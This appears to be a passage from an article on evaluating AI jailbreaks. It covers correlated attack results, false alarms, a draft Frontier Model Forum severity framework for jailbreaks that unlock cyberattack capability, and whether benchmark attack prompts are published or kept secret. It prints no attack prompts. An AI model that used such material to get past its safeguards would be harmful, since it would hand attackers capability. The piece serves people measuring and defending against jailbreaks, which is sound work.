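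Adding new requests to an evaluation helps more than running more attacks on the old ones, at least for measuring a whole category. Sending 24 requests through 11 attacks produces 264 answers, but a request that gets past a system's safeguards with one attack is more likely to do so with another. If the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.3, the 264 answers carry only as much information as 264 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 66 independent ones.

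Testing many categories also produces false alarms. With 11 independent categories and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 43 per cent chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has. An evaluator who sees a jump in one category should first retest that category with more requests.

### A severity scale with a moving baseline

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework to grade how much harm a jailbreak could do, which a success rate doesn't measure. Kumari describes it as a shared method for measuring attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it does not yet cover other dangers such as biological weapons.

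According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft has four scores, each from 0 to 3:

- Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards.
- Capability scope measures how many kinds of cyberattack it unlocks. A 0 means one specific action, and a 3 means at least two unrelated categories.
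- Ease of deployment measures how easily an attacker can put it to use.
- Ease of discovery measures how easily someone could find it.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating.

The baseline for capability gain moves as models improve. A jailbreak that scores 3 today could score 0 in two years if freely available models can do the same work by then, even if its success rate hasn't changed. The rating could also go up if a developer replaces the target with a more capable model and the same generator still works, because each success may then give the attacker more. Evaluators should therefore date each rating and repeat it after a major model release, even when the success rate is steady.

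The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and, as Tom's Hardware reports, advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### Open tests and secret ones

Keeping a test secret protects it from developers and attackers but makes its mistakes harder to find. Chouldechova and colleagues could find harmless requests in a well-known "harmful" set only because the set was public. MLCommons publishes its benchmark's methods, scoring rules and overall results but withholds the exact attacks, the code and the detailed setup of the judge, so outsiders cannot make the same check on its attack prompts.

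Maple and colleagues reported that they had mistakenly used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B to write prompts for one attack and then tested the same model, which may have made its resilience gap look too large. They noticed the overlap only after running the test. An outsider would have had little chance of finding it without their records.

MLCommons promises authorised auditors access to the full evidence, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code. A review by people with no connection to any of the developers would be more credible, especially because one of the researchers works at Google DeepMind and two of the eight systems are Google's.

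There are good reasons not to publish everything. A published prompt cannot be recalled, and although a company can block a leaked prompt on its own service, nobody can update every downloaded copy of an open model. According to McGregor and colleagues, researchers who want to improve models need open data, but a buyer or regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs a test that the developer hasn't seen.

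Publishing parts of a private test set after a delay would be better than keeping all of it secret permanently. When the owners retire a set, they could release the plain requests, the judge's verdicts and the human labels so that outsiders can look for errors. They could share the attack prompts only with vetted researchers for as long as those prompts still work on models in use. A generator should stay restricted for longer than any list of prompts, because anyone with a copy can produce new attacks on requests that the evaluators never considered.
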